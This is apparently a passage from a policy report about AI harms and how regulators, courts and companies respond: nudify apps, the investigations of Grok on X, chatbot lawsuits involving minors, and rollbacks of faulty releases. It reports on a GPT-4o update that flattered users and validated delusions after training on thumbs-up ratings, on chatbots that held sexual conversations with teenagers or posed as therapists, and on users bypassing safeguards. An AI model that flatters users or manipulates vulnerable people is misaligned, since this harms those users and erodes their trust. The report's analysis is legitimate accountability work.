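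The app stores sometimes promoted nudify apps despite their own rules against them. In the April tests, both stores ran advertisements for these apps in response to some searches, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more of them. The stores also take up to 30% of what users pay inside an app, so they earn money from products they prohibit.

Apple says that some developers add the forbidden feature after its reviewers have approved the app. This explains part of the problem, and regular re-testing would catch some of these cases. A watchdog group found dozens of offending apps through keyword searches, which Apple and Google could run at least as easily. In October, three days after the group asked Apple for comment, Apple explicitly banned apps that make non-consensual intimate images and tightened its rule against hidden features.

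Removing an app from a store stops new downloads, but people who have already installed it may still be able to use it. The apps that Apple and Google removed in October kept working on the researchers' test phones. A store also cannot repair an app's servers, so shutting the app down depends on the developer or on the company that supplies the developer's model or hosting.

There is little data on how often removed apps return. In April, searches on Google Play again brought up three apps from the January report, but two of them no longer produced nudes in the tests. Advertising is better documented. In a 2026 audit, Indicator found 11,336 advertisements for nudify sites on Meta's platforms since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but 5,909 of the 11,336 (52%) promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. This figure doesn't measure how often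 removed advertisers return, but it suggests that Meta was deleting individual advertisements without reliably blocking whoever paid for them. Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get past its checks.

Meta and Apple both failed to block Kromix, a small app that made fake nudes of real women, including well-known US politicians. Meta approved advertisements for the app, and Apple carried it in its store. Both acted only after journalists asked about it, according to the OECD's *Meta and Apple Fail to Block AI Deepfake App* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor.

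Hosting and payment firms could act against many sites at once. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify websites for Indicator in July 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let people sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase and other firms, directly or through an intermediary. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that the US National Association of Attorneys General has written to payment companies and search engines about the problem, but a letter does not oblige a company to drop a customer.

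Ding and colleagues identify eleven kinds of technology behind such images, from training data to payment processors, and argue that acting against one at a time leaves the others operating. Past shutdowns support this argument. After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to the site MrDeepFakes. When that site closed in 2025, visits to the leading nudify sites still rose slightly. But MrDeepFakes mainly hosted finished videos, so its closure is weak evidence of what would happen if the tools lost their hosts or their means of payment.

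Legal action has been slower and more selective. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* reports that Meta sued a company behind a network of nudify apps, and that a private claimant has sued ClothOff, one of the best-known services. For San Francisco's city attorney, putting pressure on Apple and Google, which have offices in California, was much quicker than finding the developers of 13 apps in their stores. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that the city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about the apps in July 2026. Apple then removed several, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026).

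### The investigations of X

Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could do so because Grok's pictures appeared on a social network. The law firm Katten explains that the UK's Online Safety Act treats AI-generated content that users share with each other the same as content made by a person. The Act excludes some chatbots that only interact privately with one user, and Ofcom (2026) acknowledged limits of this kind in February. The same picture could therefore trigger different duties depending on whether Grok posted it on X or showed it to one person.

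In February and March, Ofcom tested Grok on X from accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom staff found that some unverified accounts could still see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator then narrowed the case on 14 October, setting aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content without making findings on them. Ofcom is now concentrating on X's duties concerning illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

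Ofcom has promised another update before the end of 2026. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, whose heaviest duties fall on platforms above a certain number of EU users. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before deploying Grok's functions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

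Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk report. This is the most important legal point in the case. If a platform could leave out an AI feature because another company in its group makes the model, the reporting duty would not cover the products most likely to change quickly.

The Commission had not decided the Grok case by 3 December. Its earlier case against X, over blue checkmarks, took two years and ended with a €120 million fine in late 2025. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is now challenging the fine in court with support from the US government. X does respond to regulators, though slowly. *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that the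 Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in the checkmark case in July 2026.

Clubic reports that SpaceX's IPO documents put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. Claimants in the United States accuse xAI of leaving out standard industry safeguards.

### The EU ban of 2 December 2026

The EU has since banned the tools themselves. From 2 December, it is illegal in the EU to sell, supply or use an AI system that generates non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

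The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots, unless they have adequate technical safeguards. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that only the part of such a system that produces the forbidden images is illegal. For Grok, the ban fills a gap that the Digital Services Act might leave, because it applies whether the picture appears in a public thread or in a private app. The definition of "adequate" will matter a great deal, since people have bypassed the filters of leading developers too. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

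The law makes whoever changes an open-weight model responsible for it, so a person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model is liable for the result as if it were a new system. This seems fair to the original developer, but the liable person may be anonymous.

The ban covers a developer in Hong Kong who offers an app to people in Germany just as it covers a developer in Berlin, but collecting a fine is harder. National authorities will do much of the enforcement alongside the EU's AI Office, and Germany's authority has received just over 40 new posts for all its work on AI. Many operators have few assets within regulators' reach, and some can't be found at all. Several of the Tech Transparency Project's emails to developers bounced. These firms are judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, and a maximum fine of €35 million will not deter developers who expect never to pay it.

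The Commission is therefore also approaching the companies that connect small developers with users. On the day the ban began, it sent formal questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudify apps. This resembles Shavell's remedy of extending responsibility to a party that has money and some control. It should work fairly well for apps, which depend on two stores. Websites can survive without a store or advertising, and the four recipients did not include the companies that host them and process their payments. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go to court, which helps most when they know who made the tool.

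### The two channels compared

| | Grok on X | Small apps and sites |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images in 9 to 11 days | No count of images; ten sites had over 10 million visits in a month |
| Visibility | Outsiders had a first count within a week | Researchers must find and test each app |
| Time to restriction | 8 days to the first limit and 14 to the second | Often days after a report, but many months after launch |
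| Who must answer | One identifiable company | Developers who are hard to trace, and the large firms that serve them |

Grok produced more images in a few days than anyone had documented elsewhere, but the small sites may come close over a longer period. If every visit to the ten leading sites produced one image, they would make about 3.5 million in eleven days, slightly more than Grok did at its peak. If only one visit in ten did, they would reach Grok's total in about three months. Nobody knows how many images a visit produces on average. The surge on X lasted less than two weeks, whereas visits to the sites have stayed steady, so these less visible sites could well have done more harm over the year.

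Whether the app stores acted faster than X depends on when the measurement starts. X took eight days from the start of the surge to impose any limit, and millions of images appeared in that time. Google removed apps within hours of telling CNBC that it was reviewing them. But one app on the January list had been in Apple's store since February 2025, and another, with 5.5 million downloads, had been available since 2024. Some may have added the abusive feature later. Even so, the small apps probably lasted longer because nobody with the power to remove them was looking for them.

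X's size helped outsiders see the abuse and gave regulators a company to investigate, but after almost eleven months neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision. Nearly all the restrictions so far, on X and in the app stores, followed publicity. Such restrictions do little for a victim whose picture circulates only in a school chat group, whichever kind of company made the tool.

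## Chatbots and minors: Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI

Unlike the pictures Grok posted on X, which anyone there could see, a teenager's conversation with a chatbot usually stays on one phone, and parents may find it only after serious harm has occurred. Much of what outsiders know about harm to minors therefore comes from bereaved families' lawsuits and a leaked document. The best-known cases involve a startup (Character.AI), two incumbents (Google and Meta) and an AI-first company (OpenAI).

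### A startup with close ties to Google

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, including fictional heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. It had over 20 million monthly users in 2025, most of them young, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. That is about a fiftieth of ChatGPT's 2026 audience.

According to a lawsuit against Character.AI, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two engineers left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) repeated this account, but the claims remain allegations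 because a judge must assume at that stage of a case that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

If the account is right, it fits the economic models fairly well. Google, the incumbent, had more reputation to lose and kept its chatbot private, while a new company, Character.AI, released a similar one. But in May 2023 Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing and specialised chips in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google also hired back both founders and several key employees.

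A company that merges with a startup normally takes on its legal liabilities, while one that only licenses the startup's technology normally does not. The liabilities stay with the startup, which in this case had just lost its founders.

### The Garcia lawsuit and Google's liability

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he became addicted to the app, whose characters had romantic and sexual conversations with him, and that the company designed the characters to seem human.

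His parents had noticed that he was withdrawing and took him to a therapist, who didn't know he used the app and blamed social media. Even a professional looking for the cause missed it, so there are probably other cases that nobody has connected with a chatbot.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway kept the company in the case on two legal theories.

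One was that Google had made a component of a defective product, as a tyre maker does for a car company. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable in either of these situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially took part in integrating the component into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI's app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, supported the claim of substantial participation. Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA's would not have been enough on its own, because Google had made that technology public. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led a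 boy to believe that a character was real.

The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave it substantial help. Conway cited alleged internal Google reports about LaMDA's dangers as evidence of knowledge, and the cloud services as evidence of help. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid terrorists merely by letting them use the service it offered to everyone. Google's service, by contrast, was open only to sophisticated customers, and Google allegedly adapted it to Character.AI's needs.

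Both theories depend on what Google did before Sewell died in February 2024, because the $2.7 billion deal came five months later and cannot have contributed to his death.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman points out that Conway could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done since 2021 to correct the problems. If Google believed the problems had been fixed, it did not know that the app was defective. This is a good objection, and it makes aiding and abetting the weaker of the two theories.

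Relying on internal reports can also put companies that study dangers at a legal disadvantage. Google's employees studied the dangers of LaMDA and Google kept the model private, but the studies then became evidence against Google. A company that never looks for dangers has no such reports for a plaintiff to find. Strict liability for a defective component avoids this problem because the plaintiff does not have to show that the supplier knew about the defect.

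Garcia also alleged that the founders set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that the 2024 deal left the company a "shell". This resembles the pattern Ringleb and Wiggins described, in which a large firm leaves dangerous work to a small one. But Garcia also stated in her complaint that Google encouraged the founders to stay, which suggests that it did not plan their departure.

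The ruling poses less risk to an ordinary model supplier, such as the one behind the ten-person company's health app, because that supplier sells much the same access to thousands of customers and takes no part in designing the app. It could still be liable if the model itself were defective, because that liability doesn't depend on how closely it worked with the app company.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

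In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect on 25 November, 13 months after Garcia sued and almost 21 months after her son's death. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

That description was fair at the time, because ChatGPT and Meta's assistant still allowed teenagers to chat. But an age limit protects only the children a company can identify, and one of Garcia's complaints was that Character.AI did not verify users' ages.

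The ban was also a bigger sacrifice for Character.AI than it would have been for Google or Meta. Character.AI had one product and a mostly young audience, so it was giving up a large part of its main business.

### Settlement, bankruptcy and the value of a rich defendant

Garcia had good reason to keep Google in the case, since Google could easily pay a large award that Character.AI might have been unable to pay (the judgment-proof problem).

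No court decided whether Google was liable. According to ABC17 News, a filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". The court then dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The companies did not immediately disclose the terms, so outsiders could not tell how much of the money came from Google.

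When Character.AI and Google settled, social media companies facing similar claims were weeks from trial. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts the social media companies' decision to fight with the chatbot companies' decision to settle. The settlement spared the families a trial with an uncertain result. It also left Conway's order as the only guide to Google's liability, and an order from one trial court does not bind other judges.

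Google also faces a lawsuit over its own chatbot, Gemini. In March 2026, a father alleged in a federal court in California that Gemini had fed his adult son's delusions and contributed to the son's suicide. Google replied that Gemini had repeatedly referred the son to a crisis line. Google both provides and deploys Gemini, so the father does not need to argue that it is liable as a component supplier.

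Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlement. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer and would otherwise close the platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its lack of cash. It did not say how much each factor contributed, and lawsuits may have been a small part of the problem, since running chatbots for millions of people is expensive.

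Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). An anonymous bidder offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all its user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The two sums total about 1% of the value of the Google deal two years earlier.

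Character.AI's list of creditors and other interested parties has more than 200 entries. Under US law, a bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. A family that wanted to sue Character.AI now would have to claim a share of what remains, usually behind any lender with collateral, so it would need Google as a defendant much more than Garcia did.

The bankruptcy also created a new risk for the children who had used the app. The data for sale include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, and 2.1 million of the users are minors (Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The bidder would pay $10 million for the data and the app, or less than 50 cents an account. Constantin reports that the bidding company was set up only a day before Character.AI selected it.

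Character.AI, which holds sensitive records about children, had scheduled a bankruptcy auction for 1 December. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, and the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any transfer of the data. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that one of the company's chatbots had posed as a therapist and promised to keep everything private during tests by two consumer groups. Google and Meta also hold sensitive records about children, but neither is likely to have to sell them to pay its creditors.

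### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules for the chatbots in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. They allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to produce some kinds of false medical information.

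Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman said the passages were errors and inconsistent with company policy.

The episode weakens the argument that large firms are safer because they have more people to check their products. Several departments reviewed these rules and left the passages in. The company's size did make the problem easier to prove once the rules leaked, because big companies have to write their rules down for thousands of workers, while a ten-person company might settle the same question in a conversation that leaves no record.

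Meta changed what teenagers could do in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta says it is training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers, and limits which AI characters they can use |
| October 2025 | It announces controls that will let parents switch off private chats with AI characters |
| January 2026 | It announces that teenagers will lose access to AI characters in all its apps until a new version is ready |

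Meta announced its first limits after about two weeks and the suspension of its characters after five months. It kept its general assistant available to teenagers throughout. The suspension was a much stronger measure than the August limits, because a filter for romantic or dangerous topics can fail in a long conversation.

The leak was evidence of Meta's choices, but it did not show how many children had such conversations or whether any were harmed. A family seeking damages would have to prove both a conversation and an injury. Meta reached a major settlement with US states in August 2026, but it concerned teenagers' use of social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

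### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT afterwards and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI answered in November that Raine's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

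OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, less than five weeks after the lawsuit. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI also began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors.

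The controls came quickly, but they are weaker than Character.AI's ban because teenagers can still chat freely. They also rely on parents knowing about the account and linking it. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, but parents cannot assume that a child is safe because no alert has arrived.

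The lawsuit is still at an early stage, and the court appears not to have set a trial date or ruled on the merits by early December. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', be coordinated (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). In August, another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI, so these plaintiffs have also sued a rich incumbent that backed a younger company.

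In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI separately, as Florida had done in June.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the age ratings OpenAI chose for its app, safeguards that users could easily bypass, and warnings from whistleblowers. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

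A claim about false assurances can be easier to prove than one about a death. The Raines must show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death, and OpenAI disputes that it did. A state suing over false assurances can compare what a company promised with what it knew. The state's case can also cover children whose families never discovered the problem or could not face suing.

### The regulator's orders

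A regulator can ask for information that families and journalists cannot get. On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC asked the companies how they test for harm to children, restrict access by age, inform parents, use personal data and make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show how often each company detects a minor in distress and what it then does, which no lawsuit or leak has shown. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the answers.

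All seven recipients had large audiences, so the study did not cover small apps that rent a model and market it to teenagers as a friend, even though these apps may have no safety staff.

The FTC opened a wider investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and could seek civil penalties, but has not named every company or described the conduct it is examining (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

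| Company | How the problem became public | Main change for minors | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | End of open-ended chat, November 2025 | Settled with five families; bankrupt |
| Google, as supplier | The same lawsuit | None required by the ruling | Settled, with no finding of liability |
| Meta | Leaked rules, August 2025 | Suspension of AI characters, announced January 2026 | No ruling on the chatbot rules |
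| OpenAI | The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | Claims by families and nine states pending |

Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all made their main changes after outsiders exposed the problem. This pattern is partly due to selection, because the table would not include a company that corrected a fault before it caused harm. Google's refusal to release LaMDA in 2021 may be an example, and the public learned the details mainly because Character.AI, the startup that followed, was sued.

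### Product, service or speech?

If US courts treat a chatbot as a product, the company that made it can be liable for a defect even if the company was careful. But if they treat what the chatbot writes as protected speech, the First Amendment may block the claim altogether.

Character.AI argued that Garcia was trying to punish speech, and that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the argument. On this view, a teenager who talks to a fictional queen is taking part in a story. The argument does not require a chatbot to have rights, because people also have a right to receive ideas. Courts had dismissed earlier lawsuits that blamed violence on video games or on the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

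The main argument against this is that speech expresses somebody's message. A novelist chooses the words of a dangerous scene, but no employee of Character.AI chose what a character told Sewell. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI model.

Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She left the question open for later in the case, which settled before she had to answer it. Tech Justice Law, which supports such lawsuits, overstates the order by reading it as a decision that the output is not protected.

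For product liability, the judge treated Character.AI as a product in claims about the app's design, but not in claims about ideas or expressions within it. A Florida court had taken the same approach to the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver. The alleged design flaws in Character.AI included the lack of age checks, a way to report problems and a filter for indecent content, as well as characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

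This division works well for age checks, since a company can add one without changing what any character says to an adult. It works less well for a character's humanlike manner, because that manner consists of words. Training shapes almost everything a model writes, so a plaintiff could describe nearly any harmful sentence as the result of a design choice. A sensible limit would be to count as design only what the company sets for users in general, such as how every character responds to a mention of suicide or whether characters may claim to be human.

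The same dispute has arisen in the ChatGPT cases. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the plaintiffs may have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In a separate Florida case over a mass shooting, a victim's widow disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

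National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) identifies another open question: whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for content other people provide, applies. A chatbot company should find that protection harder to use than a social network does, because its own model composes the answer. The Munich court relied on a similar distinction when it held Google liable for AI Overviews.

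### What each answer would mean for large and small firms

| How courts classify the chatbot | What an injured user must prove | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A defect caused the harm | Pays for defects, and may pay as the supplier of another firm's model | May go bankrupt, leaving the user to pursue its supplier |
| Service | The firm was careless and this caused the harm | Can point to its testing, but internal warnings may count against it | May have little testing to show |
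| Protected speech | Usually something beyond harmful words, such as a false safety promise | Keeps most of the money it would have paid in damages | Avoids lawsuits that could close it |

Speech protection would help small firms mainly by reducing their legal costs. OpenAI can pay lawyers for years, but a ten-person company could go out of business before it won its case. If a judge could dismiss claims at the start, the small company would survive, but so would a careless competitor, and families would have little chance of compensation from either.

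State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Google could handle different rules in every state more easily than a small company, for which they would be a serious expense. If chatbot output were fully protected speech, courts could strike down many of these rules, possibly including the useful ones.

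Treating a chatbot's design as a product would do more for safety, mainly because the company that supplies the model can also be held liable. A supplier that might share liability for a companion app has a financial reason to require age checks and crisis responses in its contracts, and to cut off customers who leave them out. Small firms would have to pay for those safeguards, and some would leave the market.

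## How fast a faulty release is withdrawn: OpenAI, Apple and an AI toy maker

After the Raines sued OpenAI, the company took almost five weeks to introduce parental controls. Undoing a bad update should be quicker than adding a safeguard, because a company usually still has the previous version. OpenAI once reversed an update in five days, but Apple took about three months to withdraw a feature that produced false news headlines.

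The time a faulty release stays in use has three parts:

1. The time from release to the first public report depends on how easily people recognise the fault.
2. The time from that report to the company's decision depends on how seriously the company takes the problem and what it would lose by withdrawing the product.
3. The time from the decision to its full effect depends largely on where the software runs.

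### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it sought people's approval at the expense of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that users saw it support delusions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

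The fault came from post-training, which rewards the model for answers that score well. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

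The new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

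The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight because the testers had no numbers to support them.

By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough user feedback to act, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly without replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

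Five days is fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The ten-person company's health app, with 20,000 users, would have to run a faulty model for about 340 years to match that exposure. A company as large as OpenAI therefore needs to release updates gradually as well as withdraw them quickly. If it had given this one to 1% of users for a week, five million people could have tried it while everyone else kept the old version. That would have helped only if OpenAI had read their complaints as well as counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

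OpenAI announced several changes to its release procedure:

- Problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good.
- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will go first to users who volunteer to try them.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The new rule on blocking launches is the most important, because it could have stopped the April release. Announcing updates should also shorten the time to the first report, since users who know a model has just changed are more likely to blame the change for a strange answer. But outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI blocks bad launches as promised, because the public doesn't normally see models that a company holds back.

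OpenAI removed the worst version of GPT-4o within days, but restoring the old version did not make the model safe, because it kept a milder form of the same problem. Landymore notes in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that critics continued to find the model especially sycophantic. Several lawsuits blame it for users' deaths.

### Apple's false headlines

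Apple introduced AI summaries of notifications in October 2024 with iOS 18.1. The feature combined several alerts from one app into a short text on the iPhone's lock screen. A summary of news alerts appeared under the news organisation's name, so readers could easily mistake Apple's error for the newsroom's.

On 21 November, a ProPublica journalist pointed out a summary of New York Times alerts that read "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In mid-December, days after the feature reached the UK, iPhones showed a BBC alert falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly.

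Apple responded on 6 January 2025, after more false alerts, including one that named the winner of the world darts championship hours before the match began. The company promised a software update "in the coming weeks" to make clearer which texts were AI summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders objected that a label only transfers responsibility to users, who would have to check whether each headline was true. Google has used a similar defence for AI Overviews, and the Munich court rejected it.

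About ten days later, Apple went further and suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The suspension came eight weeks after the "Netanyahu arrested" error and about five weeks after the BBC's complaint.

The BBC was much better placed than most people who complain about AI. It had the original headline and a screenshot of the false one, and it could report the error to millions of people. If Apple took five weeks to act on that complaint, an ordinary user who noticed a garbled summary of a doctor's email could hardly expect a faster response.

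### Why software on a phone is slower to change

ChatGPT's models run on servers, so when OpenAI switches those servers back to an older model, every user's next message goes to that model and nobody has to install anything.

Apple's summaries came from a small model running on the phone itself, as the programmer Willison (2024) understands it. To change software on a phone, a company has to prepare a new version, test it on every supported device and offer it for download. Each owner then has to install it. Apple first turned off the news summaries in a test version of iOS 18.3, and the public version followed about a week and a half later. Owners who put off installing it would have kept getting false headlines unless they turned the feature off themselves.

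A company can avoid much of this delay by building in a remote switch. The phone regularly checks a settings file on the company's server, and the company can disable a feature by changing that file. Apple withdrew news summaries through a software update, so it either had no such switch for them or chose not to use it.

Running the model on the phone protects privacy, because Apple's feature also summarises messages and emails, which then don't have to go to a server. But it probably also makes errors harder for Apple to find. If Apple cannot read the summaries, it has to rely on users to report the bad ones. In December 2024, the BBC noted that Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

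The phone's software accounts for only a small part of the delay. More than nine weeks passed between the first public report and the public release of iOS 18.3, and Apple spent eight of them reaching a decision. A remote switch would have saved about a week and a half, while suspending the summaries when the BBC complained would have saved about five weeks.

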